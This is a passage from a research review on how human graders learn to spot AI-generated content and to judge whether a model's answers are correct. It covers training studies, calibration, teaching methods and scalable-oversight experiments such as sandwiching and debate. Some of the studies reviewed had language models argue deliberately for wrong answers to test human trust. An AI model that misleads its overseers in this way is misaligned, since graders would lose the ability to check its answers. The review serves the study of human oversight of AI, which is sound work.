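Milička and colleagues also conclude that feedback improved people's calibration. Their data cannot show this directly, because the confidence ratings, like those in the letter task, were not probabilities. Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2) as without (4.3). If the ratings meant the same thing in both groups, any overconfidence was about 10 points smaller with feedback, but only because accuracy was higher. This is the reverse of the predicted order, in which people correct their overall confidence before learning new cues.

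The relationship between confidence and accuracy changed more clearly. Without feedback, people were less likely to be right the more confident they were (p = 0.005), and they were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. With feedback, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be right, but this link was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Milička and colleagues analysed the groups separately and did not test the difference between them. Based on their estimates, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

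So feedback stopped people's confidence from being misleading, but did not clearly make it useful. If a team rechecked the least confident verdicts of graders like those without feedback, it would find fewer mistakes than by rechecking verdicts at random. With graders like those who got feedback, it would find about as many as by rechecking at random, or slightly more.

This change is in metacognitive sensitivity, not calibration, and it may not reflect better self-monitoring. A reader who relies on readability to identify AI text will be most confident when one text reads much better than the other, and readability is often misleading in those cases. Once they rely on it less, their accuracy should improve and their confidence should track it more closely, even if they are no better at monitoring their own judgements.

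### Seeing better, or saying "fake" more often

When people judge one item at a time, training can raise the number of fakes they catch just by making them more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 people judge 32 face images, half of them synthetic. After the first 16, one group learned to check a face region by region for flaws such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin. The other group could take a coffee break instead.

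Accuracy rose by 3.69 points in the trained group, from 67.4% to 71.1%, and by 0.2 points in the untrained group. The trained group caught more synthetic faces (79%, up from 57%) but recognised fewer real ones (63%, down from 78%). After training, it differed significantly from the untrained group on both measures. Its 2.8-point advantage in overall accuracy was not significant (p = 0.08).

Half the faces in this test were synthetic, which favours people who tend to suspect that a face is synthetic. If only one face in ten were synthetic, the same changes would reduce the trained group's accuracy from 76% to 65%.

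*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The training took about five minutes. People saw six synthetic faces with the flaws pointed out, judged ten faces with feedback after each, and then saw the flaws again. Different people took the test with and without this training.

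The table shows discrimination ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) for each study in which people judged single items. A hit is an AI-made item that someone calls AI-made, so a positive $c$ means people leaned towards answering "human" or "real". The figures for Clark and colleagues and for Rehman and colleagues are approximate because they are calculated from overall percentages.

| Group | $d'$ without or before training | $d'$ with or after training | $c$ without or before training | $c$ with or after training |
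|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: labelled examples | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Rehman and colleagues: trained group | 0.94 | 1.15 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| Rehman and colleagues: coffee break | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Gray and colleagues: super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Gray and colleagues: ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

All the trained groups became more likely to say "fake" and somewhat better at telling real from fake. Most had at first said "real" too often, so some extra suspicion helped on a test with equal numbers of real and fake items. The group trained by Rehman and colleagues ended up saying "fake" too often.

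Ordinary people had a negative $d'$, meaning they called synthetic faces real more often than they called real faces real. Training raised their performance only to chance. Like the Czech readers, they seem to have stopped relying on a misleading impression, but unlike those readers, they found nothing better to use instead.

Gray and colleagues ran a second experiment with pairs of faces, where being more suspicious of faces in general could not help. Super-recognisers picked the synthetic face 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. Ordinary people picked it 42% of the time without training and 48% with it. Some of the benefit of training therefore comes from being better able to tell synthetic faces from real ones, though the benefit was smaller than with single faces. Trained people also took longer over each decision, so part of the gain could come from looking more carefully,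 although slower people were not generally better at the task.

Training doesn't have to make people worse at recognising real material. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. In a half-hour session, an expert showed them 50 AI-made pictures and seven real photographs. The photographs had flaws, such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the session and a different 40 after it. Two groups saw the two sets in opposite orders.

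Averaged across the two groups, the paper's estimates show that accuracy rose after training by 5 or 6 points overall, about 8 on AI-made pictures and 3 on real ones. Averaging cancels out the difference in difficulty between the two sets of pictures. The paper instead reports that training raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14 on real photographs. Those figures are the difference between the two groups' gains, which overall were about 10 points and 1 point. Both groups had the training, so the difference mostly reflects how much harder one set of pictures was than the other, not the effect of training.

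The paper's separate signal detection analysis does average the groups, and its results fit these smaller figures. Discrimination rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and the analysts became slightly, but not significantly, more likely to say "AI-generated". The analysts therefore improved without rejecting more real photographs. The flawed photographs in the training may explain why, but nobody has tested the same session without them. Every analyst had the training, so some of the gain could also come from practice, although the coffee-break group in the face study hardly improved with practice.

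Explained examples may teach such signs better than feedback does. Kamali and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Geissler and colleagues that compared five ways of teaching people to spot AI-made pictures. Visual examples with written explanations improved detection more than practice with feedback did. This agrees with the older research on cue learning, in which people learned faster when someone told them what to look for.

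Response bias can also drift when nobody is trying to change it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, reports that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and people increasingly answered "fake", which the paper attributes to tiredness. Graders who work through long batches could drift in the same way.

### How well untrained people know their limits

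None of these training studies measured confidence as a probability. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) came closer by asking 136 people with no special training to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Each person labelled 20 photographs "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". The photographs were of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were real, and the rest came from six image generators.

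People were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure". They did no better on the last five photographs than on the first five. Tan and colleagues converted the confidence ratings into probabilities, with 1 as 50% and 7 as 100%. The researchers call people's confidence "well-calibrated", mainly because accuracy rose with it, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7.

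That pattern shows metacognitive sensitivity, but calibration was poor when the researchers converted the confidence ratings to percentages. The average rating of 5.18 corresponds to about 85%, so people were overconfident by roughly 20 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was also 0.20. However, the researchers chose the conversion, and participants may not have meant "7" as complete certainty.

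These people's confidence was informative without any feedback, whereas the untrained Czech readers' confidence was misleading. One likely reason is that the photographs varied widely in difficulty, so people could be confident about the obvious fakes and doubtful about the rest. Another is that the visible flaws in the easy pictures were signs of AI, while readability misled the Czech readers. Graders who check a mix of obvious and subtle mistakes may therefore seem better at judging their own accuracy than graders who see only subtle ones.

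People wrongly rejected 51% of the real receipts, often citing creases, warped paper or uneven lines of text in their comments. A longer list of warning signs would not always help, because people were already looking for flaws and needed to learn which ones real receipts have.

### Whether the warning signs survive a new model

A new generator may not make the mistakes that people have learned to spot, so what they learned may be of little use on its pictures. In the study of legal evidence, six generators worked from the same descriptions of the same photographs. People caught 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but did no better than chance on those from Flux-2-Max (51%) and Gemini-3-Pro-Image (48.5%).

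The trained group in Rehman and colleagues' study improved mainly at detecting faces made by a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes faces and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Its detection rate for these faces rose from 25% to 63%. For faces made by a diffusion model, another type of generator, the rate started at 89%, which left little room to improve, and rose to 95%. These figures are rough because each half of the test contained only four faces of each type. Rehman and colleagues expect that trainers will have to revise their guidelines for future generators.

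Gray and colleagues expect training to help less as flaws become harder to see. They point to two earlier studies of "morphed" passport photographs, which blend the faces of two people. Training helped when the photographs still had obvious flaws, such as blurred hair and jawlines, but not when the researchers had removed these and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as smooth skin.

Faces from newer generators are not always harder to recognise as AI-made, though. Gray and colleagues' participants did worse on faces from StyleGAN3 than people in earlier studies did on faces from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. But in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Kamali and colleagues, flaws were more visible in the StyleGAN3 faces. The selection of pictures may affect difficulty as much as the version of the generator does.

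Some people do seem to keep up with new models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study of five people who regularly used language models for writing. By majority vote, they misjudged only one of 300 articles, and they could also recognise text from o1-pro, which had only just come out. They looked for typical AI vocabulary, but also at clarity, originality and formality, which may stay useful as signs for longer than a particular flaw. But using AI often is not enough by itself, since it did not predict accuracy among the Czech readers.

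None of the experiments trained people on one model's outputs and tested them on its successor's, so it is unknown how quickly such training goes out of date. It is safest to assume that graders will need new examples whenever developers change the model.

### From spotting AI to spotting mistakes

A grader checking a model's answers already knows that AI wrote all of them, so signs of AI authorship help identify wrong answers only if those signs are more common in them. A smooth, formal style, for example, may suggest that AI wrote an answer whether the answer is right or wrong.

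Expertise also seems to matter differently for recognising AI output than for judging its quality. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a small study in which professional running coaches often could not tell whether a person or an AI had written a training plan. Those coaches could presumably still judge whether a plan would injure a beginner. Conversely, recognising AI text may not help people judge its claims. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) argues that if people find a text just as credible after they identify it as AI-made, they also need training in how to evaluate its content.

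The results on how people learn are more likely to carry over to graders than the warning signs are. Feedback helped the Czech readers mainly by exposing a rule that was wrong more often than right. Graders may have a similar rule, such as trusting an answer because it reads well. If well-written answers were wrong most of the time, feedback on a few dozen outcomes could be enough to weaken that trust. If they were right about as often as badly written ones, the rule would be useless but would not produce an obvious run of errors, so graders could follow it for much longer despite feedback.

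## Experiments on learning when a model's answers can be trusted

A grader who works on one model's answers for weeks can learn how often the model is right, or which of its answers are right. Suppose the model gets 80 of every 100 answers right. A grader who knows only that figure can be well calibrated by calling every answer "80% likely to be correct", but their best strategy is to accept everything, including all 20 wrong answers. Another grader, who accepts 72 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, catches 14 mistakes and judges 86% of the answers correctly.

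In signal detection terms, the first kind of learning is learning where to set the criterion, and the second raises graders' $d'$. Many studies of trust in AI measure only how much people follow it, so they can show only the first kind.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people chose whether to follow or override an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. They chose correctly in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input. With the extra information, people followed the AI more often but were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. Always following it would have produced the right choice 75% of the time, so overriding it less was enough to improve their results.

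### Learning a model's track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the first experiment they got 49% right, about chance. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

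In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. After each conversation, participants answered the question again, and those in the feedback groups then saw the correct answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

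| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Model always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One the person was unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One the person was unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | The one the person was surest about, and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | The same | 38% | – | 48% |
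| 4 (online adults) | Yes | One the person was sure about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. People followed a model that had just been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. With feedback, they followed the good model much more than the bad one. The third experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers assigned people to feedback or no feedback at random, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times. (The third also included groups who saw only a one-line hint from the model, which the table leaves out.)

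People learned how often the model was right. This did not help them judge the answer in front of them, and in the third experiment it sometimes hurt. In that experiment, everyone started the fifth conversation with the right answer, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model argued for the wrong one, so anyone who followed the model made a mistake. Feedback reduced these mistakes from 48% to 21% among people with the bad model, but among people with the good model they were more common with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). With about 50 people in each group, that second difference is roughly three standard errors. These people had correctly learned that the model was usually right, and this led them to abandon a right answer the one time the model was wrong.

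In the first experiment, the model was right in the fifth conversation for about half the participants. People adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% on a scale where Jones and colleagues treat 0% as a coin toss and 100% as certainty. Converted to probabilities, people went from about 60% sure to 88% sure without becoming more accurate. Even after feedback on four earlier questions, their overconfidence therefore grew from about 10 points to about 40.

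Results from the one-line hints also suggest that people were learning about the source and not about its arguments. Each hint named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. With feedback, people followed the hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The effect of this track record was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations.

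The fourth experiment comes closest to measuring discrimination. It compared a newer model with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. In the last conversation, people adopted the model's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (p = 0.06), a $d'$ of about 0.4. With human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a $d'$ of about 0.8. The experiment does not show whether feedback helped, because it had no group without feedback. Across all four experiments, people resisted the model's wrong answers mainly when they already knew the right one and were confident of it. The researchers estimate that people who were 90% confident in their own answer were 17 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer from the model than a wrong one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point.

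People without feedback also did not learn to distrust a model whose wrong answers they had rejected. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they adopted 81% of its right answers but only 48% of its wrong ones. By the end, they still followed the always-wrong model as much as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. A grader could likewise reject one bad answer after another without trusting the model any less.

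Each person had only five conversations, so they had seen at most four outcomes before the final question, which was the one measured. Four outcomes are enough to reveal a model that is always wrong, but they give little information about the models graders usually see. A model that is right 80% of the time will give four right answers in a row 41% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will do so 81% of the time. In the first experiment, people did not follow the half-right model significantly more than the always-wrong one (80% against 61%, p = 0.08). One final question per person is also too few to measure how well any individual can tell right answers from wrong ones.

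### Beliefs that stay put

People do not always change their estimate of a model's accuracy when they see more outcomes. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each task. On every trial, people saw whether the AI had been right, then stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave the same figure as before.

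That need not mean they ignored the feedback. The researchers compared people's answers with a standard rule for updating a belief:

$$p = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Here $p_0$ is the person's starting belief, $S$ is the number of past outcomes that belief counts as, and $c$ and $f$ count the AI's right and wrong answers since then. Someone who starts at 70% with $S = 10$ should move to 73% after one right answer and to 64% after one wrong one. If they report only in steps of five or ten points, they may reasonably stay at 70% after a right answer.

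On average, people changed their beliefs about half as much as they should have under the rule. When they did change them, the change was about the right size. Biswas and colleagues warn that this second result doesn't show rational learning, since it leaves out every case where people didn't change their beliefs. People were also more likely to change their figure when the outcome was further from what they expected. A grader who already believes that a model is 90% accurate will therefore rarely change that figure after one more right answer, but may change it after a mistake.

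### More trust without better-placed trust

In two earlier experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared outcome feedback with explanations of how an AI reached its predictions (*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*). Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own.

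Some people also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either in general or for that particular couple. Half of the groups learned after each revision what the couple had actually decided. The researchers measured trust by the weight people gave to the AI's advice:

$$W = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{AI's estimate}}$$

A person who adopts the AI's estimate scores 1, and one who ignores it scores 0.

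Outcome feedback increased this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had a smaller effect that was inconsistent between the experiments. Feedback improved accuracy less than it increased trust. It reduced people's error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.05 in the second, where the change was not significant. The charts did not significantly reduce error in either experiment.

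The results for individual cases suggest why accuracy improved so little. Among people who saw no charts, the AI's advice improved the estimate in 57% of cases, with or without feedback. It made the estimate worse in 21% of cases without feedback and 23% with it. When the advice helped, it reduced the original error by an average of 31% without feedback and 43% with it. When it hurt, it increased the error by an average of 62% without feedback and 72% with it. People with feedback moved further towards the AI's estimates, whether or not they were right to do so. Their accuracy still improved overall because this AI was, on average, more accurate than they were.

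In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that people who received feedback also reacted to the latest result. If following the AI had made their estimate for one couple worse, they gave its advice less weight when judging the next couple. This resembles the danger suggested by the lens model, that people abandon a good rule because it failed once. A poor estimate for one couple is very weak evidence about the AI's estimate for the next.

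### Learning to read a model's confidence

People can learn which of a model's answers are right if a visible cue clearly separates them from the wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour was more common and its confidence from 0% to 100%. They decided whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether they had been right.

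The two colours of dots were always equally common, so only the AI's confidence was informative. The AI was right half the time, so knowing its average accuracy did not help, and anyone who did better than 50% had to be using its confidence.

The researchers gave each of four groups a different version of the AI. With the standard version, people did best by accepting answers with more than 50% confidence. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident version and 25% for the underconfident one. The reversed version was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. The table compares the first ten trials with the last ten.

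| AI's confidence | Accuracy of people's verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% → 86% | 72% → 90% | 48% → 18% | 0.6 → 2.2 |
| Overconfident | 55% → 87% | 72% → 92% | 62% → 19% | 0.3 → 2.3 |
| Underconfident | 62% → 88% | – | – | – |
| Reversed | 42% → 69% | 51% → 73% | 68% → 35% | −0.4 → 1.0 |

The $d'$ values and the early 72% for the overconfident AI come from group percentages, so the $d'$ values are approximate. Li and Steyvers found a similar pattern for the underconfident AI but give no percentages of accepted answers for it. In all four groups, $d'$ rose significantly.

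Calibration error also fell significantly in every group, though the paper gives no values for it. This error measures how well people judged the AI, by comparing how often the AI was right at each confidence level with how often people accepted its answers at that level. Participants never said how sure they were of their own verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether they knew when to doubt themselves.

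Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a formula that separates general trust from the use of confidence. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the person treats its chance of being right as $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The term $b$ is trust in the AI regardless of its confidence. The term $w$ is how strongly the person responds to that confidence, and is negative if they think high confidence makes an answer less likely to be right. After each outcome, both terms shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At the start, people trusted the AI too much, treating an answer with 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right. By the end, $b$ had fallen from 0.6 to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. In all groups except the reversed one, $w$ rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3.

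These gains are far larger than those in other experiments with a similar number of outcomes, and the task explains much of the difference. The only cue was the AI's confidence, shown as a number on the screen, and it almost always indicated whether the answer was right. Confidence on right and wrong answers differed by four standard deviations, so a perfect observer would have judged 97% of answers correctly, and someone who found the best rule would almost never see it fail. The settings for the standard AI imply that it was right about 96% of the time when it reported 60% confidence, and only about 4% of the time when it reported 40%.

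Real models' confidence seldom separates right answers from wrong ones so clearly. If confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only one standard deviation, even the best rule would fail on 31 of every 100 answers instead of 3, and people would find it much harder to recognise that rule as the best.

Even with such a strong cue, many people could not correct a wrong assumption. With the reversed AI, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. According to the fitted formula, these people started out believing that high confidence was a good sign and ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, with $w$ near zero. The successful learners started with the same belief but reversed it. The Czech readers had a similar problem with their assumption that readable text was human.

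Every group received feedback, so some of the improvement with the standard AI could have come from practice. But practice alone could hardly have taught people to reverse their rule, because only the feedback showed that it was wrong.

### Choosing examples that show where a model fails

When a model gives no useful confidence figure, someone can still select examples that show graders where it tends to fail. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a method for doing this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. The learner decides, question by question, whether to rely on an AI or answer without it.

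1. Collect questions with known answers. Mark each one "rely on the AI" or "answer it yourself", depending on whether the AI or the person is likelier to get it right.
2. Simulate a learner who starts with some habit, such as relying on the AI when unsure. The learner departs from this habit only for questions that resemble an example they have studied, and then does what was best for that example.
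3. For each possible example, try regions of different sizes around it, where a region is the set of questions similar enough for the lesson to apply. Reject regions in which too many questions call for the opposite decision.
4. Choose the example and region that would save the simulated learner the most mistakes, add them to the teaching set, and repeat until the set is large enough.

Choosing one example at a time need not give the best set, but it can't do too badly. Let $L(\varnothing)$ be the simulated learner's loss from mistakes with no teaching, $L(D)$ the loss after the chosen set, and $L(D^*)$ the loss after the best possible set of the same size. If every question in a region calls for the same decision, then

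$$L(\varnothing) - L(D) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\bigl[L(\varnothing) - L(D^*)\bigr]$$

so the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the possible improvement. The guarantee covers only learners who behave like the simulated one.

A person works through each chosen example in four stages. They first answer the question or hand it to the AI. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommended decision. Next, they see two questions from the edge of the region that call for opposite decisions, along with words typical of the region. Finally, they write down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at questions about football". In the terms used for graders, this combines labelled examples with outcome feedback and some environmental feedback.

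The researchers tested the method with 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen by the new method, 50 studied 18 examples chosen by LIME, an existing technique for explaining a model's predictions, and 50 received no teaching.

With the new method, 25 of 50 people wrote the right lessons about where the AI failed, significantly more than the 14 of 50 who did with the LIME examples. But the LIME group also saw no contrasting questions or description of the region, and they read the last nine examples without answering them, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from choosing better examples and how much from explaining them better.

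Perhaps more strikingly, half of the people failed to find the pattern, even though the AI's mistakes depended entirely on the topic and the teaching pointed to the relevant words. A real model's mistakes are much less regular. Of the 25 who missed the pattern, 11 wrote something irrelevant. The other 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. One wrote that the AI was good at questions about "people" when it was good at questions about musicians.

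The method may also have worked less well than it could have in the experiment with crowdworkers, because it did not know which questions they would get wrong. In simulations with 30 examples, the learner's accuracy was 13 points below that of the best possible rule when the method lacked this information, compared with 6 points below when it had full information.

Teaching did not clearly improve people's results. Mozannar and colleagues scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct one. Workers taught with the new method scored 58.2 out of 100 and untaught workers scored 57.6, although the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers scored higher on questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on those they gave to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Taught workers who had written the right lessons scored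 9 points higher than those who had not, but they may have been more careful or more able to begin with.

### Telling people the pattern

Many people could not extract the lesson from examples, so a later project put it into words. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) found groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, used a language model to describe each group in a sentence, and taught people the resulting rules. The teaching raised accuracy by 5.2% when people used an AI to find traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect when they used GPT-3.5 to answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection.

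In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked why the teaching had failed on the exam questions. One possible reason is that the rules were inaccurate. In tests on known patterns of failure, the 2023 method's descriptions scored at most 3.25 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Another is that the earlier study had measured whether people answered correctly with the AI's help. Someone who knows that the AI is bad at statistics can still get the question wrong if they are bad at statistics themselves.

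In the new study, participants therefore said only whether they would use the AI for each question. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, made this choice for 20 questions, learned the 2023 descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and then made it again for the same questions. Eighteen became better at predicting where the AI would fail, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88).

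This measure suits grading better than the earlier one, because a grader needs to spot a wrong answer but doesn't always have to supply the right one. The evidence is weak, though, because the study had no control group, and people who see the same questions twice may do better the second time without any teaching. Participants also judged the questions without seeing the AI's answers, so at best they learned which topics to be wary of. That is more specific than knowing the model's average accuracy, but less specific than knowing which of its answers are wrong.

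Such rules can lower accuracy on some subjects. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Nearly all the subjects on which accuracy rose were named in the descriptions. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions that did not fit.

Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach graders. Stringham and colleagues looked for school-maths skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Even a grader who perfectly learned to distrust GPT-4o on that skill would have no warning of the other 89% of its errors. Today's models are stronger still, and their mistakes in school maths are presumably rarer and more scattered.

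### What people infer from a single answer

Examples can only help if people draw the right conclusions about answers they have not seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people draw these conclusions, which they called the human generalisation function. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

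For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For instance, seeing a right answer about a television comedy did not affect their estimate for an arithmetic question. To study the cases where people did generalise, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then asked people about more pairs of that kind. The model's predictions were fairly good (an area under the ROC curve of 0.81), so people's inferences follow regular patterns.

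Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The trained model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Question difficulty also seemed to matter. If a model fails an easy question, people expect it to fail a hard one, but they infer little from success on an easy one. This would be sensible if the model were a person, but language models break the pattern. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at simple arithmetic. It also tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle and got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

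Such surprises can make a stronger model riskier to rely on. Vafa and colleagues describe a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees it solve the hardest problems may trust it with all of mathematics, and so make more mistakes than with a weaker model that they use only for arithmetic. The researchers then checked how well people's predicted beliefs matched the performance of eight real models. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when trusting a wrong answer was penalised 99 times as heavily as distrusting a right one. The scores in the second ranking differed very little (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model). They also rest on predicted beliefs, so they are weak evidence about any particular model, and all eight models are now out of date.

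This suggests that labelled examples showing only impressive right answers could do harm, because graders may conclude that answers to easier questions need no checking. Pairs of similar questions, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, would show graders where that inference fails. The contrasting questions in the 2021 teaching method serve a similar purpose.

### Has anyone compared examples, labels and feedback directly?

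No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 gives separate groups of graders raw examples, labelled examples and outcome feedback on the same model answers. One reason may be that few researchers who study people working with AI provide any feedback. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only 6 of which gave outcome feedback.

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues covers part of the comparison. People without feedback saw four of the model's answers but weren't told which were right, so in effect they received raw examples. Those with feedback discussed the same kinds of answers and then learned the correct ones. People learned a lot about the model's record from outcome feedback and nothing measurable from raw examples. But no group read answers with the labels already attached, and the final question could not show whether anyone had become better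 at telling right answers from wrong, because the model was always wrong on it.

The 2021 teaching study covers another part by comparing two sets of labelled examples. But both groups guessed before seeing at least some of the labels, and neither saw the examples without labels. To compare all three, researchers would need to show every group the same answers, test them on a new mixture of right and wrong answers without feedback, and ask how sure they were of each verdict. None of the teams that studied people's trust in a model reported how well participants' confidence separated their right verdicts from their wrong ones, so it remains unknown whether learning about a model also teaches graders which of their own judgements to recheck.

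## Oversight studies in which people grade model answers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers can measure how well graders do only on questions whose answers somebody knows, which seems to exclude the cases that matter most. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the graders but less than a group of experts. The graders try to reach correct verdicts using whatever help the method under test provides, such as a conversation with the model. The experts take no part until the end, when the researchers use their answers to score the graders.

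The strict form of this design gives graders only raw examples, because they would have nothing else when grading a model that nobody could check. Two influential early experiments relaxed this rule.

### Early experiments that revealed the answers

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which people had five minutes to search. Each of the eight people in the analysis answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 others alone, and saw the correct answer after each one. On the exam questions, people with the model got 75% right, compared with 57% for people alone and 66% for the model at its best.

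The researchers revealed the answers so that people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People wrote down lessons, for example that the model was good at historical facts and bad at arithmetic. But accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and three of the eight people did not improve. Each half contained about 400 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the study could have missed a modest gain. It also had no group without feedback.

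The model had mixed effects on people's calibration. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. They went from slightly underconfident (by 3 points) to slightly overconfident (by 5 points), and their calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12. On the story questions, people were underconfident by 11 points without the model, and their confidence was close to their accuracy with it.

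In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In some sessions, two people who had read it argued for opposite answers. In others, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. After each session the judges learned the right answer. They also saw their scores on a leaderboard, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, with a calibration error of 0.11, and 74% of the time after talking to a human consultant, with a calibration error of 0.17.

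All the judges received this feedback, so the study can't isolate its effect. But judges can remain overconfident even after a lot of feedback. After a debate between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Judges who gave probabilities above 90% were overconfident in every version of the experiment.

### Talking to the model without learning the answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that people in the 2022 experiment had followed a simple rule of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. In that experiment, people who exchanged more than one round of messages about an exam question were less likely to get it right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. A person and a model following this rule can do better together than either would alone, without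 the person judging any of the model's answers. Their advantage comes from things the person knows and the model doesn't, and these become fewer as models improve.

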